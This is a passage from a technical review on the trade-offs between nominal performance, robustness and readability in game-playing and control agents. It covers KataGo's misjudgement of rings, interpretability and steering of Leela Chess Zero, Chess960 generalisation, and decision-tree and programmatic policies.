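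Tseng and colleagues remark that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. If the scoring rules exclude ties, one of the two players can force a win from any position. A policy that always plays a winning move when one exists will beat every opponent from positions where it can force a win. In all other positions, a perfect opponent would win whatever the policy did, so the policy can choose the moves most likely to mislead its usual opponents without worsening its worst case, which makes the same policy best by both measures.

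This argument can fail in a game with draws. A risky move might turn a guaranteed draw into a likely win against ordinary opponents but a loss against a perfect one.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the perfect policy, and a network of limited size might still face a trade-off. If judging rings correctly takes more capacity, as Wu suggests, the network might have to give up some accuracy elsewhere. (Limited capacity is also the reason networks would use superposition.) The loss of 107 points is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the training wasn't a search for the best network of that size.

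Ordinary self-play can also make a network both stronger and more fragile. As the vision transformer trained, it became stronger in normal games and more vulnerable to the original cyclic opponent. A convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern.

An early version of KataGo suggests one reason. Some of the opponents that beat later versions did worse against it, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it recognised the danger any better. When far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, which sometimes happened to save the group under attack. A stronger player avoids such moves. A network may therefore have to choose between efficient play and caution unless it can judge rings correctly and defend only when necessary.

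Other results suggest that networks can improve in both strength and robustness. KataGo's May 2024 network was slightly stronger than its December 2023 network in ordinary play and much better at resisting the attacks added to its training, although it had also trained for longer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a new network combining convolution with a transformer beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and did better on a set of cyclic positions, though it remained vulnerable.

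The misjudgement of rings is therefore best understood as a flaw that puts KataGo below the trade-off curve. A program that played exactly like KataGo except where KataGo misjudges a ring, and chose a winning move there if one existed, would be at least as strong in ordinary games and much harder to exploit. The experiments haven't shown how to train such a program, or whether a network of KataGo's size could learn to play that way.

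### Networks released since May 2024

Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, because they would have had to rework their software to run them. KataGo's training website lists an even larger network that joined self-play in April 2026, and the first transformers in the main training run followed in August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer.

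No published study appears to have trained new opponents against these networks, so their resistance to new cyclic attacks is unknown. Their ratings are a poor measure of that resistance because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks. If large rings remain rare in those games, a network could gain hundreds of rating points and still misjudge large rings.

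## A chess network that finds the winning move and rejects it

The researchers who found suspect channels in KataGo's network did not report testing the effect of changing them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) included that kind of test in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a study of another open-source program, Leela Chess Zero. They found chess positions in which Leela's network ranks the winning move first partway through its computation and then outputs a different move. They attribute this to what they call safety priors, where "safety" means caution in chess, such as protecting one's own king, reducing the opponent's threats and avoiding sacrifices.

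Like KataGo, Leela learns by self-play and combines a search with a network that gives move probabilities and predicts the result. The network also plays well without the search. The version in the study is a transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can trace a computation to particular squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this family of designs added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength.

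### Reading a move out of every layer

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It passes the activations after that layer straight to the output stage, which normally receives only the last layer's activations. This can work because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so the activations keep a roughly similar format throughout.

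Leela's design complicates this. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. After each step the network rescales the total:

new total = normalise(α × old total + output of the step)

where α is a constant. Jumping from an early layer to the output would skip all the later rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the later layers with the output of every step set to zero and kept the rescaling. They also removed the constant offsets that the later layers add. Leaving these in changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

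With the lens, every layer can play chess, so the researchers entered all of them, numbered 0 to 14, in a tournament.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. Until about layer 12, the ranking of moves correlates little with the final ranking, so the late layers mostly reorder the moves instead of raising the probability of a move that already ranked first. Some of the early layers' weakness may come from the lens, since the output stage was trained only on the last layer's output.

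### Solutions that disappear

The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one clearly best line of play. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer solved it but the full network did not. Their results imply about 450 forgotten puzzles, or two-fifths of the network's failures. The same pattern appeared in other Leela networks of different sizes.

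For closer study, they searched a database of about 900,000 puzzles for difficult ones. They kept puzzles where a weaker network gave the right first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. This produced 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. For the forgotten set, they also required that the full network give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. It is therefore unlikely that the network missed the first move because it failed to understand the rest of the line.

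The forgotten solutions are mostly aggressive. About 87% involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player falls behind in material at some point in the line, and almost half end in checkmate. In 68% of cases, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move.

In one example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability of each of four queen moves at different depths.

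| Move read after | Takes on f1 (wins) | Takes on h2 | Retreats to c8 | Retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Before the first layer, the most probable move is a rook move that isn't in the table. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability. This looks like a crude preference for captures, and the winning move happens to be a capture. By layer 12, the network has separated the winning capture from the others. The last two layers shift most of the probability to quiet moves.

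The quiet moves lose, even though they look careful. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, rates Black almost five pawns behind after the retreat to c8. Leela's own estimate gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network rates the position after the right move above the position after its chosen move. Comparing its ratings after the two moves would therefore correct nearly all of these mistakes.

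### Does the network look ahead in these positions?

With so many layers to read from, the right move could sometimes rank first at one of them by luck or because of a simple bias toward captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated three tests that Jenner and colleagues had used in 2024 to find evidence of look-ahead in the same network. All three tests concern the player's second move in the winning line, which comes after the opponent's reply.

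In the first test, the researchers altered the board slightly, such as by adding or removing a pawn, so that the solution no longer worked as well. They then copied the activations of one square from the altered board into a run on the original board. If the network relies on that square, the right first move should become less likely. The square where the second move lands had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, although no piece had moved there yet. In 86% of the puzzles tested, copying this square had a larger effect than 95% of the copies of random squares.

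The second test was on a layer-12 attention head, which passes information between squares. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. One of them carries information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection lowered the right move's probability more than cutting all the others together. In the example above, cutting it lowered the winning capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

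In the third test, a simple classifier predicted the player's second move from the activations. Its accuracy reached 79% on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. A classifier trained on a network with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

These tests support the claim that look-ahead operates in forgotten puzzles much as it does in solved ones. To test the stricter claim that look-ahead produced the intermediate solution, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the layer-12 connection removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the head. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because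 the information can also travel by other routes. For the remaining puzzles, the tests do not establish whether the network calculated the solution or reached it by a simpler rule.

### Steering against caution

To find out what replaces the solution, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of position each layer's preferred moves lead to. They used hand-written formulas from a 2016 version of Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, the measure is

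preference of a layer for c = Σₘ π(m) [c(after move m) − c(now)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

This timing fits the loss of the solutions, but testing for causation requires changing the preference. The researchers calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for a feature. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions, using no puzzles. They then added a multiple of the averaged direction to the activations of every square while the network ran, a technique called steering.

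The best setting made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It changed the activations after layer 13 by half their average length. On puzzles not used to choose the strength of this change, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way as a control, helped much less. When the selection procedure could choose any feature, layer and strength, it picked this feature at layer 13 in 180 of 200 random splits of the puzzles.

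Another possibility was that steering merely favours captures and checks, which are common in puzzle solutions. Steering with features that distinguish these moves from others tended to work better, but three of the four features related to caution worked better than expected from this tendency. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Aggressive play helps in puzzles, and a more aggressive network will sometimes find a winning sacrifice that it had never ranked first. Steering solved a much larger share of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, 62.4%, as one would expect if it also removes an obstacle to solutions the network has already found.

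An experiment with steering at an earlier layer, layer 2, supports this. On the puzzles that the network then solved, its preference for the right move rose little in the intermediate layers. About three-quarters of the increase came in the final layer, where that preference would otherwise have fallen.

At the best setting, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved, or about 1.5% of its earlier successes. Sandmann and colleagues report no games played by the steered network, so its strength in ordinary chess is unknown. Puzzles are a favourable test because they contain far more sound sacrifices than ordinary games do.

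### Is caution the price of robustness?

A network has good reason to be cautious when its calculations are unreliable. Suppose a sacrifice wins if the network has calculated correctly and loses if it hasn't, while a quiet move leads to a draw. If a draw is worth half a win, the sacrifice is better only if the calculation is right more than half the time. A network that often misjudges sacrifices should therefore avoid most of them.

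Caution would then protect the network against its own errors, which also occur in ordinary games. It could raise nominal performance and still fail in rare positions where the sacrifice works. Since this would make the network less robust to unusual positions, the network may be trading robustness for nominal performance, not the reverse.

The final layer helps in many positions. The right move ranks first after layer 13 in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles. Across the two large sets, the final layer therefore corrects about 5,500 puzzles, but it also turns about 3,800 right answers into wrong ones. It does more than make the network cautious, so its benefits can't all come from caution.

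Sandmann and colleagues have stronger evidence about whether losing these solutions was a necessary trade-off. The network is trained to match the results of a search, which visits better moves more often. Its target for each move is the share of visits that the move receives. If these targets had favoured quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles, the network would have been doing what it was trained to do.

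The researchers ran the same kind of search on the puzzles, with the original training settings. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of cases, so rejecting these moves is an error by the standard of the network's own training. The network's preferences after layer 13 were closer to the target than its final preferences in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

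The final layer raises the average training loss on forgotten puzzles, from 1.72 after layer 13 to 2.22 at the output, but lowers it on solved puzzles, from 1.03 to 0.52. It therefore lowers the average loss on any mixture in which fewer than about half the puzzles are forgotten. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds, it would perform best on such a mixture with its final layer unchanged.

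A policy that matched the search in every position would do better on both kinds of puzzle, so Leela's network is below the trade-off curve compared with that policy. It is unknown whether a network with 95 million parameters could match the search that closely, and the same question is open for KataGo and its rings. The steering result suggests some room for improvement, since one fixed change gained four times as many puzzles as it lost.

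The origin of the caution is also inferred. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that quiet moves usually work well in the training games, and that the network carries its preference for them over to positions where they fail. They think these puzzles most likely never occurred in training, but they did not examine the training games to test the explanation. They also do not know how the network implements the preference, and they ran their causal tests on only one network.

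In competition, search corrects most of these errors. The researchers compared the normal program with one that takes its move probabilities from layer 13. The next table gives the share of puzzles in which each program plays the right first move, for different limits on the number of positions it may examine.

| Puzzles | Move probabilities from | 1 position | 8 positions | 128 positions | 2,048 positions |
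|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Full network | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Full network | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The first column contains 0% and 100% because the full network's choice determined each puzzle's set. With a search of eight positions, using layer 13 gains about 1,870 forgotten puzzles and loses about 330 solved ones. A little search corrects most of the errors that the final layer would have prevented, so the final layer's caution is less useful. A policy that acts without search lacks this correction.

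None of these experiments tests whether caution protects the network against an opponent. Researchers could play the steered and unsteered networks against ordinary opponents, then train new opponents to exploit each one. If the steered network won more ordinary games but was easier to exploit, that would suggest the original network's caution made it more robust at the expense of some performance.

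### Strong play that depends on the starting position

Another chess network plays worse when the game starts from an unfamiliar position. Chess960 has almost the same rules as standard chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays without search. They put its rating at about 2750 Elo in standard chess, which is grandmaster level, but describe its play in Chess960 as closer to an amateur's.

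The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the ideas that people use in both standard chess and Chess960, such as controlling the centre or placing a knight on a well-protected square. They trained simple classifiers to detect six such ideas from the network's activations in standard positions, then tested the classifiers on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

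The accuracy of the most successful method fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for the knight idea and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper's detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6, although its summary gives drops of 10–20%. Accuracy also declined with depth in standard chess, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of general ideas, but their results have other possible explanations. A classifier trained on standard positions may itself have learned details that don't carry over to Chess960. Classifiers trained only on Chess960 also did poorly, but they had few positions to learn from. The decline with depth may mean that the later layers store the ideas in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or discard them after using them. Unlike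 the steering experiments on Leela, this study did not change the activations, so it can't show whether the network uses these ideas to choose moves.

A similar network adapted better than this account suggests. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's moves in standard games. In Chess960 starting positions, 96.5% of its moves were legal, although nothing forced it to obey the rules. Its move was among Stockfish's top three choices 52% of the time, compared with 79% in ordinary test positions. For the top ten choices, the figures were 89% and 94%. Many opening moves are about equally good, so the top-three gap exaggerates the loss of quality.

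In full games of Chess960, this network was weaker than engines that search, but the gap was smaller against Lichess users, possibly because people also lose their memorised openings, while an engine that searches can calculate from any starting position. The measured fragility may therefore depend on the opponent.

Both networks learned from standard games, so their weakness in Chess960 may come from a lack of Chess960 training data instead of a conflict between the two skills. A direct test would be to add Chess960 games to the training data, keep the network the same size, and check whether its standard rating falls.

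## Replacing the network with a policy people can read

Even after careful experiments, nobody knows how Leela's network implements its caution. Engineers can avoid this problem by replacing the network with a readable policy, such as a short decision tree. They may lose some performance and may gain robustness, although a readable policy can still fail under small perturbations.

### Copying a network into a tree

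A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its inputs, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the action. The easiest way to distil a network into a tree is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them. But this leads to covariate shift, which engineers can reduce by using DAgger, the method from the first section, with the network as the expert.

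DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give an example in which this goes wrong. One policy differs from the optimal one in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore concentrates on states where a mistake would be expensive:

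1. Run the network and record each state it reaches, with the action it chooses.
2. Give each recorded state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a). V(s) is the network's expected return from state s, and Q(s,a) is the return if it takes action a first and then continues as usual.
3. Draw a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard method that repeatedly adds the question that best separates the different actions.
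5. Run the new tree, record the states it reaches and the action the network would take in each, and add these to the records.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

In Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move, and large just before the ball arrives. VIPER's tree achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while DAgger's needed 7,967. The network played from the screen image, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Readable policies usually need inputs like these, so another part of the system has to handle the perception errors discussed earlier.

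### Training a readable policy directly

Engineers can also train a tree by reinforcement learning, with no network to copy. The difficulty is that networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment to a yes-or-no question usually leaves the answer unchanged, so training can't tell which direction is better. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja and colleagues solve this as follows:

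1. Build a tree of fixed depth in which each question compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold.
2. In each question, keep only the input with the largest weight, ignoring signs. For example, "is 2x₁ + x₂ more than 1?" becomes "is 2x₁ more than 1?", or simply "is x₁ more than 0.5?".
3. Follow the answers to a leaf, which computes the action from a linear formula with a few inputs.
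4. Take the action, and use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to work out how the weights should change. For this calculation only, treat each question as a smooth function that gives a probability of "yes".
5. Update the weights, thresholds and formulas, and repeat from step 2.

The tree acts on hard yes-or-no answers throughout training, so the finished policy is the one that training improved. Earlier methods trained a tree with smooth questions and made them hard at the end. In a pole-balancing task, that conversion reduced the score from the maximum of 1,000 to 5. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) also trains hard trees directly to avoid this loss.

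The same approach can produce logical rules. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a network whose units approximate a logical "and" or "or". They then remove the connections that don't affect its behaviour, round the remaining weights and write out the result as rules.

### Measuring readability

Following one decision of VIPER's Pong tree takes at most 16 questions, but reading the whole policy means reading 769 nodes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of effort separately. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python that runs one operation at a time, because optimised library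 code can make a large policy look as simple as a small one.

Trees were more readable than networks by the first measure, but a small network could be more readable than a tree by the second. Both measures are only substitutes for testing people. In a study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 participants rated the team's trees as easier to simulate and quicker to check than networks.

A tree can also be too large to be useful to a reader. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues against VIPER's deep trees because people can't work through their calculations by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as possible for their size, so some of that size is unnecessary.

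### Does readability cost performance?

Kohler and colleagues distilled networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 smaller policies, using linear formulas, two kinds of tree and small networks. The smaller policies almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Small networks tended to score highest on the simple tasks, and trees on the Atari games. No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task, as the first section's examples of Pong and lunar landing showed. In the game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the objects on the screen, no distilled policy reached the score that counted as success.

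The results of Paleja and colleagues suggest that some of the loss comes from distillation rather than readability. The next table gives average scores on six tasks. The distilled trees have a fixed action in each leaf, while the directly trained trees have a linear formula in each leaf. The last column shows the best of three network sizes.

| Task | Distilled tree | Direct tree, two inputs per formula | Direct tree, all inputs | Best network |
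|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 777 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar landing | 185 | 258 | 301 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 395 | 459 | 477 | 478 |
| Traffic, single-lane ring | 121.5 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.8 |
| Traffic, multi-lane ring | 1,249 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,240 |
| Traffic, figure of eight | 1,114 | 1,089 | 994 | 1,104 |

Limiting each formula to two inputs lowered the score by 14% in lunar landing and 4% in lane keeping. In the three traffic tasks, the shorter formulas did slightly better than the full ones. Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat networks by up to 33%, but this figure appears to come from comparing their multi-lane result with the average of all three networks, two of which did badly. The trees beat the best network by 3%.

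Distillation loses more when the original network is stronger. Bastani and colleagues copied a HalfCheetah network that scored 4,189 into a tree that scored 4,014, a loss of 4%. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with a network that scored 8,898 and got a tree that scored 5,023, a loss of 44%. Their tree was also much smaller, with at most 1,024 leaves, compared with 9,757 nodes in Bastani and colleagues' tree. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, their tree lost 54%. In one version of lunar landing, however, their tree outscored the network, 233 to 149.

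Ringer and Tokic then removed parts of each tree and tested it again. For pole balancing, six leaves were enough to maintain performance. On most tasks, the reward collapsed once the tree was cut past a certain point, but smaller trees didn't always score lower. In another version of lunar landing, a tree with 126 leaves averaged 164 and one with 32 leaves averaged 206, although this difference may be partly chance because scores varied widely between episodes.

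A more flexible readable policy can avoid much of the loss on Walker2d. In *SMOSE* (2025), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues train eight linear controllers together with a linear rule that picks one of them at each step. This policy scored 4,224 on Walker2d, compared with 4,358 for a network with 73,484 parameters. But each decision uses 360 parameters, more than most people could follow without help. The method also scored only 45 on a swimming task where other readable programs had scored about 280.

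### Mazes, where readability costs nothing

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a shallow tree can be optimal for one class of problems. In these problems, the agent has to reach a goal in the fewest moves, and the obstacles are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes.

In two dimensions, the proof extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds one line in each direction through the goal. These lines divide the maze into cells. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest route always goes first to a corner of the agent's current cell and then moves between points where the lines cross. The tree therefore only has to find the agent's cell and choose the best corner. Each question can rule out half of the remaining lines, so the tree's depth grows with the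 logarithm of the number of obstacles.

With 100 obstacles, there are at most 201 lines in each direction. The tree needs about eight questions to place the agent horizontally, eight to place it vertically and a few more to choose a corner. But there may be about 40,000 cells, so a person could follow any single decision but not read the whole tree. In d dimensions, the depth is at most proportional to log k + 2ᵈ, where k is the number of obstacles, so the guarantee is useful only when d is small.

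The policy remains optimal if every move has the same chance of failing and leaving the agent where it is. This robustness comes from the problem, since such failures slow every route in the same proportion. The proof does not guarantee that the policy remains optimal if an obstacle moves.

### Checking every case

Readability helps most clearly with verification, proving that a policy behaves correctly for every input in a given set. If each question in a decision tree tests a single input variable, each leaf covers a box of possible inputs. A program can then find the smallest perturbation that changes the action by measuring the distance from the current input to every box with a different action and taking the shortest.

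Suppose a pole-balancing tree pushes right if the angle is above 0.02 or the speed is above 0.3, and otherwise pushes left. At an angle of 0.05 and a speed of 0.1, it pushes right, and it would push left only if the angle fell to 0.02 or below. No error smaller than 0.03 in either input can therefore change the action. For a tree with n questions and d inputs, the work of finding this threshold grows in proportion to n × d. A network also divides its inputs into regions, but 100 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

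Bastani and colleagues ran this check on their Pong tree at five random states, and each check took less than three seconds. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, checked a separately trained network at four of the states in 12 to 649 seconds each and did not finish the fifth within an hour. The two tests used different policies and different software. Newer tools are faster, but in Kohler and colleagues' tests on small networks, verification still became much slower as the networks grew.

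An unchanged action in one state doesn't guarantee a good result over a whole game. Proving a good result also requires a model of how the game works. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they built a simpler game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers then used a solver to search for any starting position, within stated limits on the ball's height and speed, from which the tree would lose.

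The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail in this case, although it may have had other failures that nobody found. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action in the region where this failure occurred. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses from any permitted starting position. The unrepaired tree was therefore below the trade-off curve, because the repair removed its worst failure without lowering its ordinary score.

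### What happens near a threshold

When a tree has a fixed action in each leaf, small input errors don't change its action if the inputs are far from every threshold. Near a threshold, a tiny error can reverse the action. In the one-state system from the section on linear control, the next state without noise is x + u. Suppose a tree sets u to −1 if x is above 0 and to 1 otherwise. A tiny error in x near 0 can switch the tree's action between −1 and 1, while the action of the LQR, u = −0.618x, changes only slightly.

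If x starts at 0.1, the LQR brings it to 0.038, then 0.015, and on towards 0. The tree moves it to −0.9, then back to 0.1, and repeats this forever. On the earlier cost measure, x² + u², the tree averages 1.41 per step, while the LQR's cost falls towards zero. If a sensor reads −0.1 instead of 0.1, the LQR's action changes by 0.12 and the tree's changes by 2. The smoothness penalty limits this sensitivity in networks, but a fixed-action tree can't be smooth at its thresholds.

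In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) saw this switching in a simulated pole-balancing task. They distilled a network into a decision tree at most seven questions deep. To keep the tree shallow, they added an input that combines the pole's angle with its angular speed. They also added noise to the network's actions while recording its behavior, so the tree could learn to recover from bad positions.

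The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, as the network did. But the tree kept rapidly reversing its force, and the pole swung between two angles instead of settling. The reward counts only the steps for which the pole stays up, so both policies get a perfect score. On a real machine, the constant switching could cause severe wear. The paper describes the swing as bounded, but the range it gives, about ±0.5 radians, conflicts with the ±0.209 limit at which an episode ends.

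The problem doesn't affect every tree. Bastani and colleagues also found that a pole-balancing tree with a perfect score was unstable, as was the network it copied. Neither brought the pole to rest. They then trained a new tree with linear formulas in its leaves, using a controller based on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) as the teacher. Near the upright position, the new tree uses a single formula, so the system crosses no threshold there. This tree also scored perfectly, and they proved that it brings the system to rest from any state in which every variable is within 0.03 of its target. The proof uses a close approximation to the true equations.

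### Readable racing drivers on new tracks

Supporters of readable policies have also claimed that such policies cope better with unfamiliar conditions. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Its method searches for short programs that imitate a trained network, then adjusts the best one to improve its driving as well. The programs switch between simple controllers that respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

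The programs drove more slowly than the networks on the training tracks, but finished new tracks where the networks crashed. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up, found that decision trees generalised better than networks but worse than programs.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed and the same penalties for sliding sideways and leaving the centre of the track. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The brackets show how many of the networks that learned the training track also finished the new one.

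| Track | Program | Network, usual reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

A network can therefore generalise to new tracks if its reward doesn't push it to drive at the limit. Driving cautiously made it 43% slower on G-Track-1 and 32% slower on Aalborg. On G-Track-1, most of this slowdown was avoidable, because the program was only 13% slower than the fast network and still finished both new tracks. When trained on Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the program on all three tracks. Neither kind of policy is consistently closer to the trade-off curve.

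The cautious reward also made learning unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap of G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 did so on Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that the programs would also crash on new tracks if the search optimised them more thoroughly for speed, but they didn't test this.

Rajabpour and colleagues found another explanation in Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. Earlier networks that saw the whole grid failed when its size rose from at most 12 × 12 to 100 × 100. The researchers gave a simple network the robot's last action and otherwise only the information available to the programs, which covered the cells around the robot. This network scored perfectly on the large grid in four of five tasks, while the earlier programs did so in two. Restricting the inputs prevented the network from relying on details that change with the size of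 the grid. Readable policies often have this restriction built in, but it can also be applied to networks.

The evidence was mixed in a parking task where the car had to leave a tighter space than in training. Networks succeeded 86% of the time in training and 18% in the tests, while programs succeeded 26% of the time in training and 16% in the tests. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did.

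Programs have a clearer advantage when a task needs an exact procedure. In a maze with few walls, a language model that wrote and revised programs found breadth-first search, which explores positions in order of their distance from the start. The search program solved mazes of any size, while networks with memory mostly failed even at the training size. But the program could jump between positions while it explored, so it and the networks did not face quite the same task.

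### Robust networks make better trees

Robustness can also make a policy easier to copy. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained two networks with similar scores for each of three tasks. They added noise to each network's estimates of how good the actions were and measured how much noise it took to lower the network's score. They then distilled every network into trees with linear formulas in the leaves.

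In pole balancing, both networks scored 500. Trees copied from the less tolerant network scored 15 to 19, no better than random actions, while trees copied from the more tolerant one scored 54 to 75. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, only the trees copied from the more tolerant network reached the top, even though their value estimates were less accurate. A likely reason is that copying introduces small errors, and a tolerant network chooses the right action despite them. Results on the third task were mixed.

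Even the better pole-balancing trees were poor compared with the nearly perfect ones that other distillation methods produce. Green and Sheppard added noise only when testing the networks, so their results don't show that the trees were robust. They suspect that the worst trees drifted into states where the network had no reliable policy, and propose training the network further on those states before copying it again.

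## Using explanations to test, repair and hand over decisions

When no readable policy performs well enough, engineers can keep the trained network and use explanations of its behaviour to decide what to test, what to repair and when a person should take over.

### A map of an agent's behaviour

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, tested a method of this kind on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The method estimates two numbers for each state and action. One is the expected future reward. The other is the expected future cost of breaking safety rules:

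Q_risk(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)], starting with action a in state s

where c is the cost at each step and γ is the discount factor. Separate networks learn both estimates by observing the agent, so the method doesn't need access to the agent's own network.

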